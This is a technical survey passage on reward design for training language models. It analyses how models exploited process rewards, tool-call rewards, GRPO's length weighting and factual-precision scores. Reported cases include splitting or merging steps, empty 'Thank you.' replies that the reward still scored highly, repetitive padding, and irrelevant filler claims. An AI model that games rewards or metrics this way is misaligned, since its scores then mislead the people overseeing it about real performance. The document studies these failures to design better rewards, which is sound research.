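In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) also used differences between scores. A judge scored each step of a solution by comparing it with a reference solution. They credited each step after the first with the change in score from the previous step, and the first step with its own score minus the last step's score, so the credits in any solution add up to zero. For example, scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give credits of −0.75, 0.25 and 0.5.

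Before training, about 98% of the model's answers contained at least one of the heading symbols that mark steps. After training, many answers contained one or none. Xiang and colleagues mainly blame a separate rule that gave zero reward to answers over a length limit. The number of steps did not collapse in a run without this rule, but that run used a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The formula may have contributed, because it discourages the opening step of any solution that later improves.

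### Using the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued that summing step scores was the main cause of these failures. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score instead. Researchers already used minimum scores to choose among finished solutions, since one wrong step can invalidate an argument.

In one of their examples, a solution has three steps that plan an approach, then six that carry it out and reach a wrong answer. When rewards are summed, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The three planning steps receive 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six working steps receive negative amounts. The first working step scored 0.90, but the bad steps after it reduce its credit to −0.17. Training on these values encourages the model to plan and discourages it from solving the problem. After training, the model's answers described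 what to do without doing the calculation.

PURE credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and later steps with zero. To implement this without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r_i by a weight and then add up the results as usual:

r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T).

When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The experiments used T = 0.1. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, the ordinary sum is 1.9 and the weighted sum is almost exactly −0.5. Repeating the first step ten times would add 9 to the ordinary sum and practically nothing to the weighted sum.

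In the main comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at round 25. By round 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training with the minimum score remained stable for more than 200 rounds. Versions that used the PRM reached a given accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the rounds that training with a verifiable reward took.

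The final results are less clear. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for the PRM alone, but its five listed scores average 48.3%, the same as the reported average for the verifiable reward alone. Combining the PRM with known answers to a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and each reward alone scored 60.0%. The results come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they do not reflect any later collapse.

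The minimum did not prevent the model from writing too few steps. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted from each step's score the average step score of other solutions to the same problem, so solutions with more steps lost more. If two solutions both have a total score of 0.8 and the average is 0.1, a solution with two steps ends up with 0.6 and one with eight steps ends up with 0. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that separated steps and wrote each solution as a single long step. In one such answer, it calculated the length of a line in a triangle as √545, or about 23.3, when the correct length was 30. Cheng and colleagues removed this bias by spreading the comparison over a fixed maximum number of tokens instead of the number of steps.

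Even with that correction, every run that relied only on the PRM eventually failed, at round 270 in the main experiment. The model began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all, while its reward continued to rise. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for these words could not reflect that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues call these zero-step answers. Known answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems were enough to prevent the failure in the main experiment, because such replies cannot match a known answer.

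Adding a step can never raise the minimum step reward, so padding a solution doesn't help. The same property favours short answers, especially when the PRM makes mistakes. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of each other. A correct solution with 19 steps has a 68% chance of avoiding a false rejection, while the same solution written in 39 steps has a 45% chance. The model can improve its odds by merging steps or leaving out any that the PRM might reject.

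The minimum also stays the same when a model adds repetitive steps that score above the worst step. In another run, Cheng and colleagues combined known answers with PRM rewards twice the usual size. At round 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in a correct answer. Training reinforced these solutions and collapsed four rounds later. Counting them as wrong did not help much, because the model switched to near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

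### Multiplying the chances that each step is right

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, proposed a reward that depends on every step but cannot grow through repetition. Their model estimates h_t, the probability that step t makes the solution go wrong, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the whole solution is right is then the product of all the terms 1 − h_t. The reward for each step is

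log(1 − h_t),

which is never positive. Added up, these rewards equal the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution is right.

If the risk estimates are accurate, the model can gain little under this reward by splitting or merging steps. If it splits a step with a 5% risk of error into two steps with risks of about 2.5% each, the chance that both are sound is 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95%, the same as for the original step. A harmless repetition has no risk and earns nothing. In practice, an estimator may assign a small risk to every step, which would penalize extra steps, or overlook a mistake in a long step, which would favour merging.

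When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores from two existing kinds of process reward model (PRM), it wrote long, repetitive answers, and its reward rose quickly while its accuracy fell. Training with their own reward remained stable without known answers. The resulting model averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for PURE without known answers and 43.7% for training with known answers alone. PURE did better on one of the six.

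An empty answer contains no risky steps, so it could still get a total reward of zero, the highest possible value, unless the estimator treats a missing solution as wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not report this failure in their runs.

### Rewarding tool calls

An agent that uses tools also decides how many events it produces, because it chooses how many times to search a database, run a calculation or request a weather report. *ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards for tool use. Each task was made up of smaller questions with known answers, and agents had up to 32 turns to complete it with tools that ran as real code.

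Suppose that a task contains n smaller questions and the agent solves m of them with c calls. Recall is m/n, the share of the questions solved. Precision is m/c, the number of questions solved per call. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 = 2m/(n + c).

The table applies the three rewards to a task with five questions.

| What the agent does | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
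| Solves one question with one call and stops | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Solves four questions with five calls | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Solves all five questions with twenty calls | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

When Tian and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the number of turns rose sharply and training collapsed. An extra call can raise recall but never lower it, so the agent had no reason to stop. When they rewarded precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply and training collapsed later. The agent could score well by making very few calls. When they rewarded F1, both the number of turns and training remained stable. The three runs differed only in their rewards, so this is good evidence that the rewards caused the difference, though Tian and colleagues present the results as training curves and report no repeated runs.

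The formula shows when another call is worthwhile. If the call solves one more question with probability q, the expected F1 rises when

q > m/(n + c),

which is half the current F1. An agent that has solved four of five questions with four calls has an F1 of 0.89. It should attempt the fifth question only if a call has more than a 44% chance of solving it. An agent that has solved one question with four calls has an F1 of 0.22 and should continue if the chance is above 11%. F1 therefore charges for each call, but the charge rises with the agent's success so far. A designer who needs every question answered may find it too high, because the agent would give up on a question that it could solve 40% of the time.

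F1 is more robust here than a ratio over reasoning steps because the agent controls only part of it. Someone else wrote the list of questions, so the agent cannot raise m by splitting one question into four. It can only change the number of calls, and an unnecessary call always lowers the score. But an agent able to combine several operations into one call could still raise its precision, much as the mathematics model put its whole solution into one step.

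Tian and colleagues also added irrelevant tools to each task so that the agent had to learn which ones to ignore. The agent performed worst when they provided only the necessary tools, which they attribute to the lack of pressure to improve precision. With the full method, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 58.1% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, up from 48.5% after training on examples alone. The average number of steps per smaller task rose only from 3.1 to 3.2, so the improvement did not come from much longer interactions.

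### Capping or fading a process reward

Another way to limit these incentives is to cap the total reward an agent can earn from steps or calls. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each successful tool call earns 0.1, up to a total of 0.3. Calls after the third earn nothing, so an agent can never earn more from calls than from a correct answer. However, an agent that cannot solve the task still has a reason to make three needless calls.

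A cap is also less effective when the training algorithm rescales rewards within a group, as GRPO does. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the step component could not exceed 0.4 but still led to step inflation. Capping each step separately is even less effective because the agent can earn more reward by adding steps, unless the cap is zero or below, as in Clip.

A designer can also reduce the weight of the process reward during training until only the final outcome counts. The agent then gets early guidance on hard tasks and eventually gains nothing from extra steps. But an agent that has already learned to add needless steps won't necessarily stop. If those steps carry no penalty and don't make a correct answer less likely, the outcome reward gives the agent no reason to drop them. If they have already stopped the agent from reaching correct answers, as in the collapsed runs, the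 outcome reward may be zero on every attempt and provide no signal for correcting the habit.

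## Training experiments where answer length sets the weight of an answer

A model can also influence its own training through the length of its answers, even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Training adjusts the model token by token, so the algorithm needs a rule for combining the tokens of short and long answers. The original rule in GRPO, the algorithm used in the step-inflation experiment, penalizes each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token wrong answer.

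### How GRPO turns a group of answers into an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which resembles an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question, which saves the memory that network would need, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer receives that advantage. After averaging over the tokens in some way, the algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

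Suppose a group has G answers, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one has −√(k/(G − k)). With half of them right, the advantages are +1 and −1. With one right answer in 16, they are +3.87 and −0.26. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model, so the averaging rule matters only for questions with mixed results.

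### Three ways to average over tokens

Let T_i be the number of tokens in answer i and A_i its advantage. Let g_(i,t) be the change to the model that would make token t of that answer more likely. Leaving aside some limits on the size of the change, GRPO updates the model by

(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t A_i g_(i,t).

It averages within each answer and then over answers, which makes it a per-episode mean with answers as the episodes. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, replaced this with a pooled mean, which divides by all the tokens in the group:

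(1/Σ_i T_i) Σ_i Σ_t A_i g_(i,t).

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant C, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write:

(1/(G × C)) Σ_i Σ_t A_i g_(i,t).

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

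Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, and two right answers of the same lengths. The wrong answers have an advantage of −1 and the right answers +1, and the average length is 550 tokens. The table shows the size of the weight on each token and on each whole answer, with C set to 2,000 and the same advantages used for all three rules. The rules also share a factor of 1/G when the DAPO divisor is written as G times the average length, so the table omits that factor.

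| Divisor | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Group's tokens (DAPO) | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The weights are penalties for wrong answers and rewards for right ones. GRPO penalizes each token of the long wrong answer least and rewards each token of the short right answer most. The other two rules give every token in the group equal weight, so the long answers have ten times as much total weight as the short ones, whether they are right or wrong.

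### Which rule causes the length bias

Equal weight per token follows from the aim of maximizing expected reward, though it may seem to favour long answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the standard update as the reward multiplied by this sum, with no division by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues reach the same formula. Dividing the formula by a constant changes only the size of the update.

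GRPO's extra factor of 1/T_i in effect replaces each answer's advantage, A_i, with A_i/T_i. In the example, the two wrong answers are then worth −0.01 and −0.001, and the two right answers are worth +0.01 and +0.001. The model therefore does better by making its wrong answers long and its right answers short.

These two tendencies can offset each other. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if right and wrong answers have the same lengths, making all of them longer by the same factor gains nothing. The bias can have a larger effect when the model can change the length of its wrong answers separately from that of its right ones, for example by continuing to write after a calculation has gone wrong.

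DAPO's rule has a much weaker version of the same bias, because an answer's own length is part of the group's total. Suppose the other 15 answers in a group of 16 average 500 tokens. A wrong answer of 100 tokens brings the group's average to 475, and one of 1,000 tokens brings it to about 531. The penalty per token is about 11% lower for the long answer, versus 90% lower under GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes this difference.

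Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Verma blames the length bias on averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within each answer first, which is GRPO's original rule. Verma argues that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens, but the formulas show that this happens under the rule Verma recommends. When the average runs over all tokens, each token of the long wrong answer gets the full penalty, so the answer as a whole gets ten times the penalty of the short one.

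Verma is right that long answers have more influence on the update when every token counts equally. When the long answers are wrong, that influence discourages length. Verma also says Dr. GRPO was built to remove this bias, but Dr. GRPO instead removed the division by each answer's own length.

### Measured lengths of right and wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. A model based on Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar difference in length. Because Dr. GRPO changes the advantage as well as the divisor, these comparisons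 do not isolate the effect of changing the divisor.

The same division also appeared in code for PPO, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by it is harmless.

A smaller measurement also supports this. *R$^2$PO* (2026) compared answers to the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after 100 rounds of GRPO. The average length of right answers hardly changed, from 211.6 to 212.0 tokens, while that of wrong answers grew from 281.2 to 295.3. The increase is only 5% and may partly reflect a change in which questions the model got wrong. As a model improves, the questions it still fails tend to be harder, and these may need longer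 answers anyway.

Experiments that train on only right or only wrong answers avoid mixing the two length tendencies. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO's rule favours short answers in the first case and long answers in the second. *RL in Name Only* (2025) tested a simpler training method with a similar length bias. The model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than the model trained on right answers alone.

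Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several training objectives in otherwise similar set-ups. Two of them, GRPO and DRPO, divide by each answer's own length. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, both left wrong answers much longer than right ones, and training was unstable. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, training was stable with both methods.

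The difference may come from how much answers to the same question varied in length. The standard deviation of those lengths was 110% of the average for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% for the other model. When lengths vary a lot, dividing by each answer's length gives tokens in short answers far more weight than tokens in long ones.

Nohara and colleagues also tried to shorten answers by generating 16 per question and training only on the shortest eight. Answers grew longer instead, eventually exceeding those trained with DAPO's rule. They hypothesize that discarding long answers also discards the long wrong ones, so training never penalizes them. This would be an extreme form of GRPO's bias, with the weight of a long wrong answer reduced to zero. The method seemed to work at first because the logging code calculated the average length after removing the longest answers.

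### Why answers can shrink under GSPO

Dividing by an answer's own length can also make answers shorter overall, as happened with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO. The two differ in how they limit the size of an update. Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so training often uses one batch for several updates. The algorithm divides the current probability of what the model wrote by its probability when the model wrote it, and stops adjusting that probability once the ratio has moved far enough. GRPO applies this limit, known as clipping, to individual tokens, while GSPO applies it to whole answers, using the geometric mean of the token ratios.

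Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, show that GSPO's update still contains the factor 1/T_i. In GRPO, they argue, the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, so the length bias has little effect. GSPO's clipping upsets this balance in two ways:

- When an answer reaches the limit, GSPO drops all its tokens at once, so it discards many more tokens than GRPO does.
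- In practice the limits are uneven. In these experiments, training could raise the ratio by 0.25% but lower it by only 0.2%, and more wrong answers than right ones reached their limit.

The remaining update comes mostly from right answers, and the division gives more weight to the short ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with GSPO under otherwise identical conditions. Its answers grew longer with GRPO and became much shorter with GSPO.

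Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the factor 1/T_i. They compared the two methods on two text models. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are each a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for US high-school students.

| Model and method | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
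| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.4%. The vision-language model averaged 45.6% accuracy on six benchmarks with LUSPO, 44.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with GSPO, although GRPO did better than LUSPO on two of them.

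Answer length still has an effect under LUSPO, because LUSPO keeps GSPO's ratio. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) point out in *ReSPO* that this ratio depends on how long the answer is. If training has doubled the probability of a right answer, the average ratio per token is 2^(1/100), or about 1.007, for an answer of 100 tokens and 2^(1/1000), or about 1.0007, for one of 1,000. With an upper limit of 1.0025, training stops reinforcing the short answer but continues to reinforce the long one. This effect disappears if the algorithm uses each batch for only one update, because the ratio is then always 1.

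### Balancing right and wrong answers

Giving every token equal weight has a different drawback when wrong answers are longer than right ones. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that the total weights of right and wrong answers are then proportional to their average lengths, so wrong answers that are three times as long on average get three times the total weight. GRPO's rule keeps the two totals equal, but only by giving every answer the same weight regardless of length.

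Balanced Aggregation averages separately over the tokens of right answers and the tokens of wrong answers, then weights each average by its number of answers. The table shows the size of the total weight on each answer in a group with two right answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 600 and 1,000 tokens.

| Rule | Right, 100 | Right, 300 | Wrong, 600 | Wrong, 1,000 | All right | All wrong |
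|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group's tokens | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |

Huang and colleagues call the imbalance in the second row a bias, but in a different sense from Liu, Chen and colleagues. The imbalance is consistent with maximizing expected reward, since the standard formula for doing so also produces it. However, the imbalance can still make training less stable. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all tokens, the training loss of Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted far above zero, while it stayed close to zero under the other two rules.

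Balanced Aggregation also brings back some of the original length bias. If every wrong answer doubles in length, the penalty on each of their tokens halves. If a group has only one wrong answer, the rule divides that answer's penalty by its own length, as GRPO does.

Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. The table gives average accuracy across six benchmarks at the end of training.

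| Model and training set | Own length | Group's tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced rule's gains were modest. It finished training first in three of the four settings, but in two of those it led by only 0.3 points. When ranked by the best result at any time during training, it came first in two of the four.

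Huang and colleagues suggest that averaging over all tokens works better when answer lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers have similar average lengths, and that GRPO's rule works better in the reverse case. They place Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the first group and Qwen3-1.7B in the second. The results only partly fit this explanation, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished higher with GRPO's rule on DAPO-17k. The explanation is consistent with Nohara and colleagues' finding that GRPO's rule was unstable on the model whose answers varied most in length.

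### How much of the extra length is useful reasoning

Researchers often took longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason, especially after the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew during training. That model was trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the length bias can also make answers grow, so growth is not clear evidence of reasoning. They also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reconsidered its own work more often than its base model did, but that the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

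The bias cannot explain all of the growth in answer length, because answers also lengthened under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Length also depends on the training problems. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GSPO on one dataset, its answers kept getting shorter. When they added DAPO-MATH-17K, whose problems need more complex reasoning, its answers grew longer under the same rule. If longer answers are more often right, any of these rules can lead the model to write more.

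Removing the division by length made wrong answers shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiments and made answers longer overall in the LUSPO experiments. Both results are consistent with the formulas, because the division favours long wrong answers and short right ones, and the net effect depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the update. A change in average length is therefore poor evidence about reasoning unless researchers also report accuracy and give separate lengths for right and wrong answers.

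Nohara and colleagues trained models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate answer length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% when trained without a penalty, when its answers averaged more than 12,000 tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the pattern persisted when they doubled the maximum length allowed in the test, so cut-off answers do not explain it.

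The model's most frequent answer to each question kept improving with longer reasoning, even where the accuracy of individual answers levelled off or fell. The other attempts became more scattered. Taking a vote among many attempts may therefore benefit from lengths that make a single attempt less accurate. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose across the whole range of lengths for two of the three models. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 27.4% to 35.6%.

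The bias also does not seem to explain every performance difference between training methods. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, and found the same performance trends when it repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO's unbiased rule.

### A biased update and an exploited reward

The length bias in GRPO affects only how strongly training discourages a wrong answer. The answer's reward is 0 whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. Under process rewards, by contrast, a model can get a higher reward for the same solution by splitting its steps (step inflation).

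The two problems therefore look different in training records. When a model exploits the reward, the reward rises while accuracy on separate tests stagnates or falls, whereas with a biased update, wrong answers can grow longer while the reward stays flat. A designer can correct the update by changing only the divisor, but this would not stop a model from splitting its steps if doing so still increased the reward.

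A designer can also put a length penalty in the reward. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Answers longer than 16,384 tokens also lost an amount that rose linearly to a full point at 20,480 tokens. Adding this penalty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%, and then averaging the loss over all tokens raised it to 42%. They found that the change in averaging mattered more for stability than for accuracy, since GRPO's averaging rule had failed to discourage long answers full of gibberish and repetition.

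## Scores over the claims and questions a model chooses

A request for a biography or for medical advice usually has no single right answer, so evaluators often split the response into claims and count how many are true. The model then decides which claims enter its score, whereas a mathematics problem has one final answer to check, however long the solution is. On a quiz with definite answers, the model may still be able to choose which questions to answer.

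### Factual precision and safe claims

Factual precision is the share of a response's claims that a source of evidence supports. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates it for biographies by breaking the text into facts that each contain one piece of information. VeriScore, from 2024, also works for other subjects. It extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results.

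Suppose a response makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them. Adding a claim with probability q of being supported changes the expected precision from F/T to (F + q)/(T + 1), which is higher whenever q is greater than F/T. A model can therefore raise its expected precision by adding claims that are more likely to be supported than its average claim, or by leaving out claims that are less likely to be.

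For example, a model makes ten claims about a little-known architect. Five have a 95% chance of being supported and five have a 65% chance.

| Response | Claims | Expected supported claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Only the five safest | 5 | 4.75 | 95% |
| All ten, plus ten certain facts about architecture in general | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| All ten, with one of the safest repeated ten times | 20 | 17.5 | 87.5% |

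BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, penalises short and repetitive output. It calculates the share of a translation's words and short phrases that also appear in a human reference translation, but it credits each one only as often as the reference contains it. With this clipped count, a translation that consists of "the" seven times has a precision of 2/7 instead of 7/7 if the reference contains "the" twice. BLEU also applies a brevity penalty, which multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c) when the translation's length in words, c, is less than the reference's, r. A translation half as long as the reference therefore keeps 37% of its score.

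Both defences need a reference, and an open-ended question rarely has one. VeriScore instead uses K, the median number of claims that a group of models makes, and estimates recall as F/K, up to a maximum of 1. The expected length therefore depends on which models are in the group. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the F1 for one set of biographies was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. The K of 5 came from a group of twelve models, five of which were versions of a model that tends to answer in one word.

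That model's precision was also misleading because its answers were very short. The model had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but it averaged only 0.6 claims per biography. On a set of more varied requests, most of its answers contained no claims. Its precision there was 10.1% with those answers counted as zero and 78.1% with them left out.

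### Training a model on factual precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a faster version of VeriScore. Their full reward for a properly formatted response is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × w.

The first term is a slightly altered precision. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. In the third, w is 1 if a language model judge prefers the response over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues use this comparison to reward relevance and general quality.

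The extra 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero when a response makes no claims. It also discourages very short answers, since one supported claim out of one earns 0.5 and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. With this formula, another claim raises the expected reward whenever q exceeds F/(T + 1). A claim that is certain to be supported always raises it, whether or not the claim answers the question.

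The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, a stronger model not used in the training, preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
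| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone made the responses more accurate and more detailed but lowered their win rate with the judge. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures again and lowered the win rate further. Chen and colleagues found that the responses contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

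The relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. Increasing the weight on detail tenfold brought the problem back. With λ = 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims earns a response about 0.07, while relevance can earn it at most 0.1. With λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims earns only about 0.002, so some of the difference between the second and third rows may be due to chance.

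The model also learned to write less when its training responses were selected by ordinary precision (F/T). Before the main training, Chen and colleagues generated ten responses to each question and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest F/T. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then trained the model on pairs of responses that differed in precision but had nearly equal lengths. This restored the detail and raised precision to 67.8%, but it did not make the claims relevant, and the win rate was only 37.8%. All of these measurements come from automatic checkers and judges, since human checking would have been too expensive.

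### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues call a claim that is supported but irrelevant a filler claim. In October 2026 they published attempts to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including the one by Chen and colleagues. For every model that answered at length, about two fifths of the long responses contained filler claims. For biographies, the share ranged from 36% to 46%.

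The reward from Chen and colleagues rose with the number of filler claims. Amatya and colleagues trained one model on this reward without its relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. Under the full reward, neither response would have received the relevance bonus, but that bonus is worth only 0.1.

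These results show that the reward favors filler, but not that training on it taught the model to write filler, which the original model already did. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the original model's precision on biographies from 35.1% to 28.3%. The precision of the model trained on the full reward fell less, from 34.2% to 30.1%. On more varied requests, the trained model's precision fell slightly more than the original's, by 15 points compared with 13. Amatya and colleagues used only about a tenth of the original number of training steps and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their run did not reproduce the large gain in precision, but longer training might.

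The two-fifths figure is probably too high. A language model labelled the claims as relevant or irrelevant, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 300. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

VeriScore also has no equivalent of BLEU's clipped counts. It gave one biography separate credit for two nearly identical claims that its subject was a community leader.

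Metrics that score a whole text at once can have a similar weakness. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six metrics that compare a summary with its source. Adding sentences with no content raised scores on most of them, often by more than the gap between a less factual model and a more factual one. Adding random sentences from the source to an inaccurate summary could raise its score as much as correcting the error. Asking a general language model for a rating was the most robust method, although the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source.

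### Adding precision to rubric rewards

Another way to reward open-ended answers is to write a rubric for each question, a list of points that a good response should include. The reward is usually the weighted share of those points that the response includes. This is a form of recall, so extra material can raise it and seldom lowers it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rewards for medical questions and found that its responses became almost four times as long. A judge that did not see the rubrics preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

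FORK combines recall with a measure of precision. It divides the response into units of about one sentence, and a unit counts toward precision only if it is both factually correct and necessary. To judge necessity, FORK gives each rubric item one point of credit and splits it equally among the units that address the item, so if four units address the same item, each gets a quarter of a point. FORK then adds up each unit's credit across all items, and a language model sets the minimum total that counts as necessary for that response. Splitting the credit limits how much a response can gain by repeating itself, as BLEU's clipped counts do.

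With P for precision and R for recall, the reward is

(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

This is the ordinary F1 when β = 1, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. The table compares rewards on the medical test questions.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 1.0 |
| Rubric recall | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
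| Rubric recall with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

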